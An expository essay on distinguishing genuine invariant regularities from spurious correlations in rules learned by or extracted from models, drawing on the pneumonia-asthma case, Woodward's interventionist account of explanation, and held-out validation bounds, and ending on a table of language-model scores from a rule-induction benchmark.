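# Telling Real Regularities from Spurious Correlations in Rules Learned by or from Models

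## Learned rules and what they claim

In machine learning, people fit a computer program, called a model, to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. A hospital might fit a model to the records of earlier patients and use it to estimate who is likely to die. This process often produces a *learned rule*, which is a pattern, an equation or an if-then condition that the model has learned or that somebody has extracted to understand the model. The *phenomenon* is the part of the world that the model predicts, which in this example is the course of an illness.

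A doctor may want to use these rules to check what a model does before trusting it with patients. A scientist may hope that a model with good predictions has picked up something about nature that nobody had noticed. In both cases, training favours any association that helps to predict the data at hand, including associations that exist only because of where and how people collected the data. A rule based on such an association can look excellent until circumstances change. A rule can also misdescribe the model, the world, or both.

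### The forms a rule takes

The simplest form is the if-then rule. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the Rule Learner program to predict which pneumonia patients would survive. One of its rules predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Analysts can also chain such rules into a list, where each line applies only to the cases that no earlier line covered. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces a list for stroke. Its last two lines give the remaining patients a risk of 4.6% if they are 70 or younger and 8.7% if they are older.

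An equation puts numbers on the same kind of claim. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the contribution of asthma to a patient's predicted risk as

RiskScore = w × hasAsthma + b

where hasAsthma is 1 for patients with a history of asthma and 0 for everyone else, w is a weight that the model learns, and b is a constant. The score is in log odds, so one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A negative w means that the model gives people a lower risk if they have asthma.

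A rule can also be an ordinary sentence about a model's behaviour, such as "the model rated this man as high risk mainly because his blood pressure was so low". A person or another program may have written it.

The most ambitious form attributes an algorithm to a neural network, a model with many simple connected units whose learned weights mean nothing to a human reader. For example, someone who studies the internal parts of a network that has learned to add might propose that it works column by column and carries the one, as children do at school. This is a claim about the steps inside the network, and two networks that always give the same sums could use different steps.

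### The pneumonia rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their records covered 14,199 adults who had entered 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death from 46 facts about each patient. The researchers fitted the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

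Caruana, who had worked on that project, and his colleagues report that the rule learner produced "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)" on one of the pneumonia datasets, meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients, even though asthma is a disease of the airways. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner.

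Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of every 100 asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 20 go to an ordinary ward, where 20% die. That makes 4 + 4 = 8 deaths per 100 asthmatics. If 11 of every 100 patients without asthma die, asthma looks protective in the records, and any competent learning program will find the pattern. But if all 100 asthmatics went to the ordinary ward, about 20 would die, assuming the two groups of asthmatics were equally ill to begin with.

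The rule is true of the records but a bad guide to who may go home. The Pittsburgh researchers knew about this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues point out that the database held only hospital patients, so any model fitted to it learned to predict a low risk of dying *in hospital*. To use such predictions to advise sending people home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death under hospital treatment would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails in cases like asthma, where the treatment made the risk low. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would provide ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected one as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

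How solid is the story? Neither of the two papers from the 1990s prints the asthma rule, so the episode rests on the account that Caruana and colleagues gave two decades later. The pattern itself is on firmer ground, because they found it again in the 14,199 records with a newer kind of model. That model adds up one curve for each fact about the patient, plus ten terms for pairs of facts:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

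A reader can therefore inspect the asthma term on its own and see that it lowers the predicted risk. Their further claim that asthmatics face *much higher* risk outside hospital is weaker, because they give no figures for it and the database, which has no outpatients, could not have supplied any. *Interpretable machine learning* nonetheless repeats the higher risk as known fact. The case against the rule does not depend on that claim. If intensive care accounts for the good results, the records contain no evidence that asthmatics would do well without it.

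The researchers judged the neural network too risky to try on patients, even though on one dataset it had beaten logistic regression, a standard statistical equation, by 0.86 to 0.77 on AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor). They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight in the equation and change it.

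The newer model justified some of that worry, because it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. They suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a similar model with the same asthma effect and sets the term to zero, calling this a conservative edit. That seems the better choice on this evidence, because the records discredit the negative sign without establishing a positive one.

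In his 2017 slides, Caruana remarks that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to forecast what will happen to asthmatics who get the care they usually get, and the rule is fine for that purpose. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen if the care changed. We can say whether the rule is true of the world only after specifying which of these predictions we mean.

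### True of the model, true of the phenomenon

How well a rule describes the model is a separate question from how well it describes the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) represents the two relationships as a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. *Fidelity* is how well g* describes what h* does, regardless of what the world is like. Other writers call this faithfulness or descriptive accuracy.

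Fidelity is hardly an issue when the model is itself a short list of if-then rules. It matters when the model is opaque, because analysts often fit a second, simpler model to its outputs and read the rules off that, and the simpler model may match the opaque one closely or only roughly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) mentions decision trees and rule lists as simpler models of this kind.

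A rule can be right or wrong on each count, which gives four combinations. The four examples here all come from the pneumonia work, and in the last, a hypothetical reader mistakes a rising curve for rising survival.

| Rule | The model in question | True of the model? | True of patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer raises the risk of death | Caruana and colleagues' additive model | Yes | Very probably |
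| Asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous | The same model | Yes | No |
| Old age raises the risk of death | A six-variable network from Cooper and colleagues' study | No | Yes |
| Cancer lowers the risk of death | The additive model, with its graph read upside down | No | No |

People tend to overlook the third row. One of the eight models in the Pittsburgh comparison was a Bayesian network, a web of conditional probabilities, and its learning procedure had left age out. Its scores may still run higher for older patients, who tend to have more of the findings it uses, but age plays no part in the calculation. Explaining a prediction by the patient's age would therefore be medically sound but wrong about the model, and nobody would have much reason to check such a sensible explanation.

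In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that people cannot reliably tell whether a surprising explanation comes from a flawed model or from a faulty method of explaining a sound one. Somebody who saw "asthma lowers risk" in a summary of a neural network could blame either the network or the method used to summarize it.

The Pittsburgh researchers made an inference of this kind when they found the asthma rule in the rule learner and attributed it to the neural network too. The 2015 paper calls it certain that the network had learned the rule, while the 2017 slides say "probably". The inference is reasonable, since both models learned from similar records and the pattern helped to predict them, but neither text reports a check on the network itself. Even if a check had confirmed that the network learned the rule, it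 would not have shown whether the rule holds for patients because, as Oh and Jin argue, a faithful account of an accurate model need not be an account of how the phenomenon works.

### Spurious correlations and their opposite

The asthma rule expresses a *spurious correlation*, an association that holds in the data but breaks when the conditions that produced it change. Asthmatic patients in those hospitals did die less often, and the next year's records would probably have looked the same, so "spurious" here does not mean accidental. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a model uses to make predictions.

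Many spurious correlations come from a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither affects the other. For example, in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, patients have a lower risk if nobody measured their blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function. Doctors seem to skip the test for patients who look healthy, and these patients tend to survive, but skipping it does not itself lower their risk. The asthma rule instead reflects a real causal chain, in which asthma leads to intensive care and intensive care prevents deaths. That chain holds only as long as hospitals keep giving patients with asthma intensive care.

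An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Using the asthma rule to decide admissions would be an intervention on treatment, because the hospital would send asthmatics home when a computer rated them as low risk, whatever their doctors would otherwise have done. This would end the practice that had made the rule accurate. Moving to another *environment* is a less drastic change. An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or an experimental condition. A hospital that treats asthmatics on ordinary wards might never show the pattern.

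The opposite of a spurious correlation is an *explanatory invariant*, a relation that keeps holding when its own variables and the background conditions change, within a range stated as part of the claim. For example, a link between very low blood pressure and death from pneumonia is plausibly invariant for adults under ordinary hospital care, but less obviously so for newborn babies. Why some relations hold in this way is a question about causes.

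### Three tests

*Held-out validation* checks a rule on data not used to find it. For example, *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derives a risk rule from 14,199 hospital patients, then checks it on 38,039 others and on a further 2,287 people, including outpatients. *Perturbation stability* means that a rule persists when someone changes things that should be irrelevant, such as the sample of patients, the wording of an input or the training seed (the random number from which training starts). A *counterfactual test* changes the thing the rule is about and checks whether the outcome changes as the rule predicts.

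Perturbation and counterfactual tests are easy to confuse because both involve changing something and observing the result. If the rule is right, a perturbation should leave the outcome unchanged, whereas a counterfactual change should alter it. The tester must be able to predict the direction of that change beforehand, and preferably its size. A model that gave every patient the same score would therefore pass every perturbation test of its inputs but fail the first counterfactual test of any rule about what changes its scores.

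Whether a change is a perturbation or a counterfactual test depends on the rule. For Rule Learner's rule about patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood, changing the patient's sex is a perturbation, and so is changing the age from 19 to 21, since both ages satisfy the condition. Changing the age from 21 to 80 is a counterfactual test. For a rule that old age raises the risk, even changing the age from 19 to 21 would be a counterfactual test, though a weak one.

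An if-then rule about patients under 23 implies nothing about older patients, such as the 80-year-old. In the Pittsburgh system, another rule would decide that case, or the system would predict high risk by default if none applied. A tester has to add "and otherwise the risk is higher" before there is a claim about older patients to check. The equation form needs no such addition, because it already implies that if hasAsthma changes from 1 to 0 and the rest of the patient's record stays the same, the score should change by exactly −w.

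The asthma rule would pass that test. Because w is negative, deleting asthma from a patient's record raises the predicted risk, as the rule implies, so the rule is true of the model. But the edit changes only the record, not the patient's treatment. A counterfactual test on patients would require sending some asthmatics home and recording whether they died.

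## What separates an invariant from a spurious correlation

### Why fit is not enough

More than one rule fits any set of observations. Suppose someone measures y at x = 0, 1, and 2 and gets 0, 1, and 2. The rule y = x fits perfectly. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. When x is 3, the first rule predicts 3 and the second predicts 9. A fourth measurement there would settle that disagreement, but anyone could then write another equation that fits all four points and gives a different prediction for a fifth.

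The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), described a case where it is harder to reject a rule for being needlessly complicated than it is with the longer equation. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, the observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as they support "all emeralds are green". But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be blue, while the second predicts that it will be green.

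The form of a vocabulary doesn't show whether it is the right one. "Grue" can seem rigged because its definition mentions a date, but whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

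Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this doesn't solve the problem either. The answer is at least odd, because it describes a habit of ours without giving a reason why predictions that follow the habit should come true. So accuracy on existing data cannot, by itself, show which learned rule is the real regularity.

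### Relations that survive intervention

We can use some true generalizations, but not others, to infer what would have happened in cases that never occurred. All copper conducts electricity, so a wooden spoon would have conducted it if it had been made of copper. But if all the men in a room are third sons, it doesn't follow that another man would become one by walking in.

Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) builds a theory of explanation around changes like these. He argues that a relation between X and Y explains something only if we could, in principle, use it to change Y by changing X. He developed the theory further in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the possibility of intervention is essential to causation and explanation in that theory.

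Not every way of changing X is a fair test. Suppose that some process I, such as a coin toss that decides who gets a drug, changes X. Woodward counts this as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

1. I changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
2. The rule under test predicts that this change in X will change Y.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I does not correlate with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

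A drug trial breaks condition 3 if patients find out they are getting the drug and the hope helps them recover. It breaks condition 4 if the healthier patients end up in the group that gets the drug. But if the drug works by killing bacteria, it doesn't matter that the treated patients have fewer bacteria, because that is how the drug affects recovery. A natural event that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention.

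Woodward's example of a relation that fails is the one between a barometer and a storm. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings the storm, so the reading is a good predictor. But if someone picks readings with a random number generator and nails the dial in place at each one, storms will come as often as before, whatever the dial shows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable rather than observing it. In that notation, P(storm | reading is low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading is low)) equals P(storm).

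Interventions can therefore separate rules that fit the same data equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability*, also by Woodward, gives a pair of models for three variables. Here is a version with numbers filled in:

- Model 1: Y = 2X + U, and Z = X + 3Y + V
- Model 2: Y = 2X + U, and Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

U, V and W stand for everything the models leave out. Model 2 comes from replacing Y in model 1's equation for Z with 2X + U, so both models imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z, and no amount of passive observation of these three variables could favour either. But if someone raises Y by one unit without changing X, model 1 predicts that Z will rise by 3, while model 2 predicts that Z won't change.

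Almost any rule survives changes in its surroundings, so an invariant must also survive some changes to the things it is about. Woodward's example of a rule that doesn't is "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". This would stay true if Mars were in a different place or if the air pressure in Paris rose, but it fails if someone slips a penny into the pocket, because the penny doesn't turn into a dime. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, still holds when someone changes one of the quantities it relates. If someone heats a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by 10%, as the law predicts.

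A rule can have no exceptions and still not identify what makes the difference. "Men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant" is true of every man who takes them, but a man who stopped would not get pregnant either. The rule is true as a plain if-then statement, which implies nothing about men who don't take the pills, but it is false as a claim that the pills make the difference. The pneumonia rule about patients under 23 likewise doesn't show whether its conditions make the difference.

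### Objections and replies

Critics have called theories of this kind circular because the definition of an intervention uses the idea of a cause. Woodward concedes that he cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. He replies that the four conditions concern how I works and what else affects Y, so none of them requires us to know already whether X affects Y. An experimenter can know that a coin toss decided who got the drug without knowing whether the drug works. That seems right, though it means that nobody can run such a test without already having some causal knowledge.

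Some laws leave nothing to intervene on. Woodward discusses the law that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. This law rules something out rather than relating a change in one quantity to a change in another. We have no clear idea of what it would be to turn a material object into a non-material one, and the law doesn't predict what would happen to the object's speed if we did. Woodward accepts that the law is therefore not invariant in his sense and does not explain why a particular particle stays below the speed of light, even though nothing physically possible could break it. His position is consistent, but people who think the law does explain the particle's behaviour will see it as a reason to reject his theory. The objection matters less for learned rules, most of which connect things that can vary.

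Other interventions make sense but are beyond anyone's power. Nobody can move the Moon closer to the Earth, yet we don't doubt that the Moon causes tides. Woodward only requires that the relation correctly describe what would happen if someone made the change, and we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates two versions of this reply. One replaces the equation for X with a chosen value, without specifying how anyone could bring that about. The other requires a coherent theory that describes the intervention and what would follow, even if the intervention is physically impossible. Woodward admits that "possible" is not a very clear notion here. A rule about something nobody can change may still be causal, but the evidence for it must come from theory or from events that happen to act like interventions.

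Many real mechanisms work only in some places and under some conditions, so hardly anything in medicine or economics would qualify as a true regularity if it had to hold everywhere. Woodward argues that invariance comes in degrees, and that a relation qualifies if it holds under some interventions on its own variables. He borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined someone measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. On a flat, dry road the relation might be very accurate, and a driver could use it to control the car. But a hill, a headwind, different fuel or dirty spark plugs would disrupt it. Woodward holds that the pedal explains the speed within that range, but not very deeply, because the laws behind the engine hold under far more changes. A new admissions policy would disrupt the asthma rule much as an engine fault disrupts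 the pedal rule.

Ranking rules by their range is sometimes easy. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. It holds wherever the ideal gas law does and also in some dense gases where the simpler law fails, so it is more invariant. When each of two rules holds under changes that break the other, Woodward has no general way to say which has the larger range, and much is left to judgement. He points out that each science has its own view of which changes matter most. In physics, for example, fundamental laws should not depend on where or when an experiment takes place.

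Haavelmo also complained that the pedal rule doesn't explain the car's inner workings, which might suggest that a real regularity is one with a known mechanism. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, leaves open whether laws and mechanisms might better explain what it means to say that a drug causes recovery.

None of this solves Goodman's riddle, because someone can always construct a grue-like rule that agrees with the original rule in every experiment performed before t and differs from it afterwards. Interventions rule out many rivals that observation alone can't, such as one of the two models for X, Y and Z, but they can't rule out every rival.

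### Where spurious correlations come from

Correlations between X and Y that fail under intervention or in new conditions commonly arise in five ways. The table describes the causal diagram for each in words.

| Source | Causal diagram in words | What removes the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No arrow connects X and Y, directly or through anything else | A fresh sample |
| Confounding | Z causes X, and Z causes Y | Setting X independently of Z |
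| Selection of cases | X and Y both affect whether a case enters the data | Including the missing cases |
| An effect used to predict its cause | Y causes X | Setting X |
| Measurement artefact | The measuring process changes both the recorded X and the recorded Y | Measuring in a different way |

Chance correlations appear whenever people search enough variables. If someone tests 1,000 irrelevant facts about patients and accepts any correlation that would turn up by luck at most one time in twenty, about 50 will look like discoveries. Most of these will disappear in new data, but correlations from the other four sources will usually recur because whatever produced them is still present.

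The barometer is a case of confounding. Selection is less intuitive, so here are some invented figures. Suppose one adult in ten has condition A, one in ten has condition B, and neither condition makes the other more likely. A hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Every patient without A must therefore have B, while only 10% of patients with A also have B. A model fitted to the hospital's records would learn that A strongly protects against B. This rule would also work on next year's patients, but not on the general public.

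A well-known example from image recognition also involves how people gathered the data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures show green pasture and most of its camel pictures show desert, so it learns to label green scenes as cows and sandy ones as camels, and then fails on a cow standing on a beach. They suggest comparing pictures from different places. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass varies between countries, while the shape of a cow does not. Researchers often destroy this evidence by shuffling all their data together before training.

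A measurement artefact produces a correlation that exists only in the records. Suppose one ward's monitor reads too high for both pulse and blood pressure, while another ward's is accurate. In the combined records, patients with a higher pulse will tend to have higher blood pressure, even if the two are unrelated in the patients.

Not everyone thinks pooling data is such a problem. Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text, can separate spurious relations from necessary ones because they train on text from so many contexts. Given enough variety, training can identify which preceding words make a difference to the next one. How far this argument holds depends on exactly what varies, as a small calculation can show.

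### A worked example with two rules

The example adapts one from Arjovsky and colleagues, with a medical story added. Let X₁ be the severity of a patient's infection, Y the inflammation in the lungs, and X₂ the reading from a blood test for inflammation. Each number is a distance from the average, so 0 is a typical patient. The three quantities arise like this:

- X₁ varies between patients with variance 1
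- Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance t

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and noise is random variation unrelated to anything else. The better the testing machine, the lower the value of t.

Two researchers each propose a rule for predicting inflammation. Rule A is that Y equals X₁. Rule B is that Y equals two thirds of X₂. Two thirds is the best multiplier when t = 1, because the best multiplier is the covariance of X₂ and Y, which is 2, divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2 + t. We can compare the rules by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual Y.

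Rule A misses only the noise in Y, so its error is 1.00 whatever the machine. Rule B's miss is

Y − ⅔(Y + test noise) = ⅓Y − ⅔(test noise)

Since Y has variance 2, the mean squared error of rule B is 2/9 + 4t/9. With t = 1 this is 0.67, so anyone who checks both rules on new patients from the same hospital will prefer rule B. The best prediction from both variables at t = 1 is ½X₁ + ½X₂, which lowers the error to 0.50. The table shows what happens if the hospital changes its machine and nobody refits the rules.

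| t | Rule A | Rule B | Half X₁ plus half X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.67 | 2.75 |

Predicting 0 for everyone gives an error of 2, so once t passes 4, rule B is worse than ignoring the patient. On a machine better than the original, rule B's error would fall below 0.67, so a spurious rule doesn't have to get worse in every new setting. Someone who tried it only on better machines might conclude that it was robust.

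New samples from the original hospital don't expose the problem either. If researchers repeatedly fit both rules to fresh groups of 1,000 patients, the multiplier in rule A will typically be within about 0.03 of 1, and the multiplier in rule B within about 0.015 of two thirds. Both rules replicate in every sample, and the spurious one, rule B, varies less.

Pooling data from different machines helps somewhat. If half the patients come from a hospital with t = 1 and half from one with t = 10, the best model with both variables puts a weight of 0.85 on X₁ and 0.15 on X₂, which gives some support to Pietsch's view. But in the original example, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the noise in X₂ at 1 and set the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A model fitted to equal amounts of data from each puts a weight of about 0.94 on X₂. Variety reduces reliance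 on a spurious variable only if it weakens the link between that variable and the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a training method, invariant risk minimization, to find rules like A, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the practical version can miss them even in very simple problems.

Interventions distinguish the two rules more clearly. If someone could set the severity of infection to 3, inflammation would average 3, as rule A predicts. Among patients whose blood test happens to read 3 on the original machine, inflammation averages 2, as rule B predicts. But if a clerk writes 3 on every patient's chart regardless of the test, rule B still predicts 2, while inflammation averages 0. If the clerk wrote 1,000,000, rule B would predict inflammation of about 667,000, and rule A's prediction would not change.

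Rule A also has a limited range. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) explains that a causal rule carries over to a new environment, even one that changes the predictors drastically, only if the environment does not act on the outcome directly or change how the predictors produce it. A new drug that lowers everyone's inflammation by 2 would break that condition and raise rule A's error from 1 to 5. Bühlmann shows that when the condition holds, the causal rule has the smallest worst-case error across environments of any linear rule.

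Causal rules stay constant in such environments, but so can rules that aren't causal. Rules A and B would both stay the same across two hospitals with the same kind of patients and the same machine. "Inflammation averages 0" also holds however bad the testing machine gets, but it doesn't help tell one patient from another.

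## Held-out data from the same source

### Splitting the data

The simplest way to test a learned rule on new data is to hold out some of the existing data when searching for the rule. Suppose an analyst with the records of 5,000 patients shuffles them, sets 1,000 aside and searches for a rule using only the other 4,000. When the rule is final, the analyst counts how often it is right about the 1,000. A rule that only fits chance patterns in the 4,000 records should do worse on the 1,000.

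Analysts usually try several versions of a rule, for example with two, three or four conditions, so they often split the data into three groups instead of two. They fit each version on a *training set*, choose the one that does best on a *validation set*, and score it on a *test set*. Camacho (2025) points out in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* that models often score higher on the validation set than on the test set. The chosen version did best partly because it suited those particular validation cases.

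Setting data aside is expensive when there are few records. *Cross-validation* uses every record for both purposes, at different times. The five-fold version works like this:

1. Shuffle the records and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Set group 1 aside, find a rule using the other four groups, and score it on group 1.
3. Do the same with each of the other groups set aside in turn.
4. Average the five scores.
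5. Find a final rule using all the records.

This can produce six different rules. One might set its age limit at 21 and another at 24, and nobody has tested the final one on records it didn't learn from. The average score therefore describes the procedure for finding rules better than any particular rule. If the analyst also has to choose between versions, that choice needs its own round of cross-validation inside step 2, an arrangement called nested cross-validation. With ten versions and five groups at both levels, the program must fit 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 rules to get one average.

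The analyst compares the rule's predictions for the held-out patients with the model's outputs to measure fidelity, and with the patients' actual outcomes to find out whether the rule is true of patients. A rule could match the model's outputs for 950 of the 1,000 patients but the actual outcomes for only 870.

A score also needs a baseline. About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so the rule "everyone survives" would be right about 89% of them. In a simulation by Camacho, 1% of 1,000 cases were positive, and a classifier made between 112 and 135 mistakes over ten runs. The rule "always answer negative" would make only about ten. But the classifier ranked cases fairly well, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.89, and could be much more useful than that rule if missing a positive case does great harm.

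### Why predicting counts for more than fitting

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly if nobody used them to build it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) adopts the terms *accommodate* and *predict* for the two cases. A hypothesis accommodates data if it was designed to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Data that were already known can still count as predicted. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but many philosophers count it as a prediction of his theory because he seems not to have used it to build the theory. A rule that fits held-out records predicts them in the same sense, even if a hospital collected them on the same day as the training records.

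The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) follows the debate from William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference whether the hypothesis came before the data. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger.

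Patrick Maher gave an example that favours prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both predict heads for the 100th toss, but we would trust only the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person probably has some method that works.

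Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust both people about the next toss, although one still only watched. Lange attributes the difference in Maher's version to our suspicion that the watcher's list was an arbitrary string, in which the first 99 results are no evidence about the next.

Data can also strongly support a hypothesis that someone built from them. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from everyone's scores. The result fits the scores perfectly and could hardly be false. But she also discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. Some strong correlations were bound to appear by chance, so finding them was weak evidence of a real link.

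These examples suggest that accommodation itself is not the problem. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that it is defective only when it doesn't guard against *overfitting*, or fitting the accidents of a sample as well as its regularities. That seems right for learned rules. A program may try thousands of candidates, and its user may have no idea how many would have fitted the data by luck. The user doesn't need to know that number to test the chosen rule on data that played no part in choosing it.

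John Worrall argues that when researchers use data to set an adjustable number in a theory, the data support that value only if there is independent reason to believe the rest of the theory. Researchers can thus use the pneumonia records to set the weight on asthma, but doing so does not show that the equation should be a sum of separate weights.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. Data that came before a hypothesis are less likely to be faked, because nobody can fake data to suit a hypothesis that doesn't exist yet. He thinks prediction can still have other advantages. Held-out records can have the advantages of both, because they existed before the rule and played no part in finding it. An analyst could still undo this by dropping records that don't fit the rule after seeing how it scored.

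### How large the error can be

Even an honest test has some luck in it. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Applied to a rule's error rate, it says

P(|held-out error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of held-out cases and ε is the margin. The true error is the rule's error rate over all the cases that the same source could produce. If we want 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. With 1,000 held-out cases the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a rule that gets 10% of them wrong probably has a true error rate below 14.3%.

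This holds for a single rule that the analyst chose before looking at the held-out cases. If the analyst scores k rules and reports the best, there are k chances to be misled. The probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times the probability for a single rule. To keep the total at δ, which is 0.05 here, the margin has to grow to

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

| Held-out cases | One rule | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
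|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 20.4 points | 25.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

Trying 10,000 rules instead of one increases the margin by less than a factor of two, because the margin depends on the logarithm of k, the number of rules tried. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula also clarifies the philosophers' dispute. Accommodation does little harm when the list of candidate rules is fixed in advance and short enough. If someone writes down 10,000 rules and then uses 1,000 patients to pick the best, the 8.0-point margin applies to those same patients, without any held-out data. But 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient have about a billion possible combinations, and a sufficiently flexible program could give each combination its own answer. The formula then gives a margin of far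 more than 100 points, which is too wide to exclude any level of accuracy. With held-out data, the formula again has to cover only one rule.

If-then rules often have much wider margins of error than the size of the test set suggests, because only the cases that meet a rule's conditions count. If 40 of 1,000 held-out patients meet them, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 21 points for the rule's error rate among those patients. The bound is cautious because it allows for every possible error rate. For a rule that is right about 90% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.9 points with 1,000 cases.

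### Rules proposed by language models

Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, used fresh cases to test rules written by eleven language models. Each of the 600 puzzles describes several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects each, and a default that some of the objects break. For example, the default might be that anything touching a red object is round, unless it is exceptional. The model has to write one formula that picks out the exceptional objects in all the worlds. A formula is valid if the default holds for every remaining object, and a valid formula is better if it picks out fewer exceptions.

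A program then checked the formula on five worlds the language model had not seen. The table gives the results for six of the models, which Batzoglou tested between January and March 2026. Length is the average number of symbols in the formulas that were valid on the given worlds.

| Model | Valid on given worlds | Valid on fresh worlds | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
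| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 11.1 |

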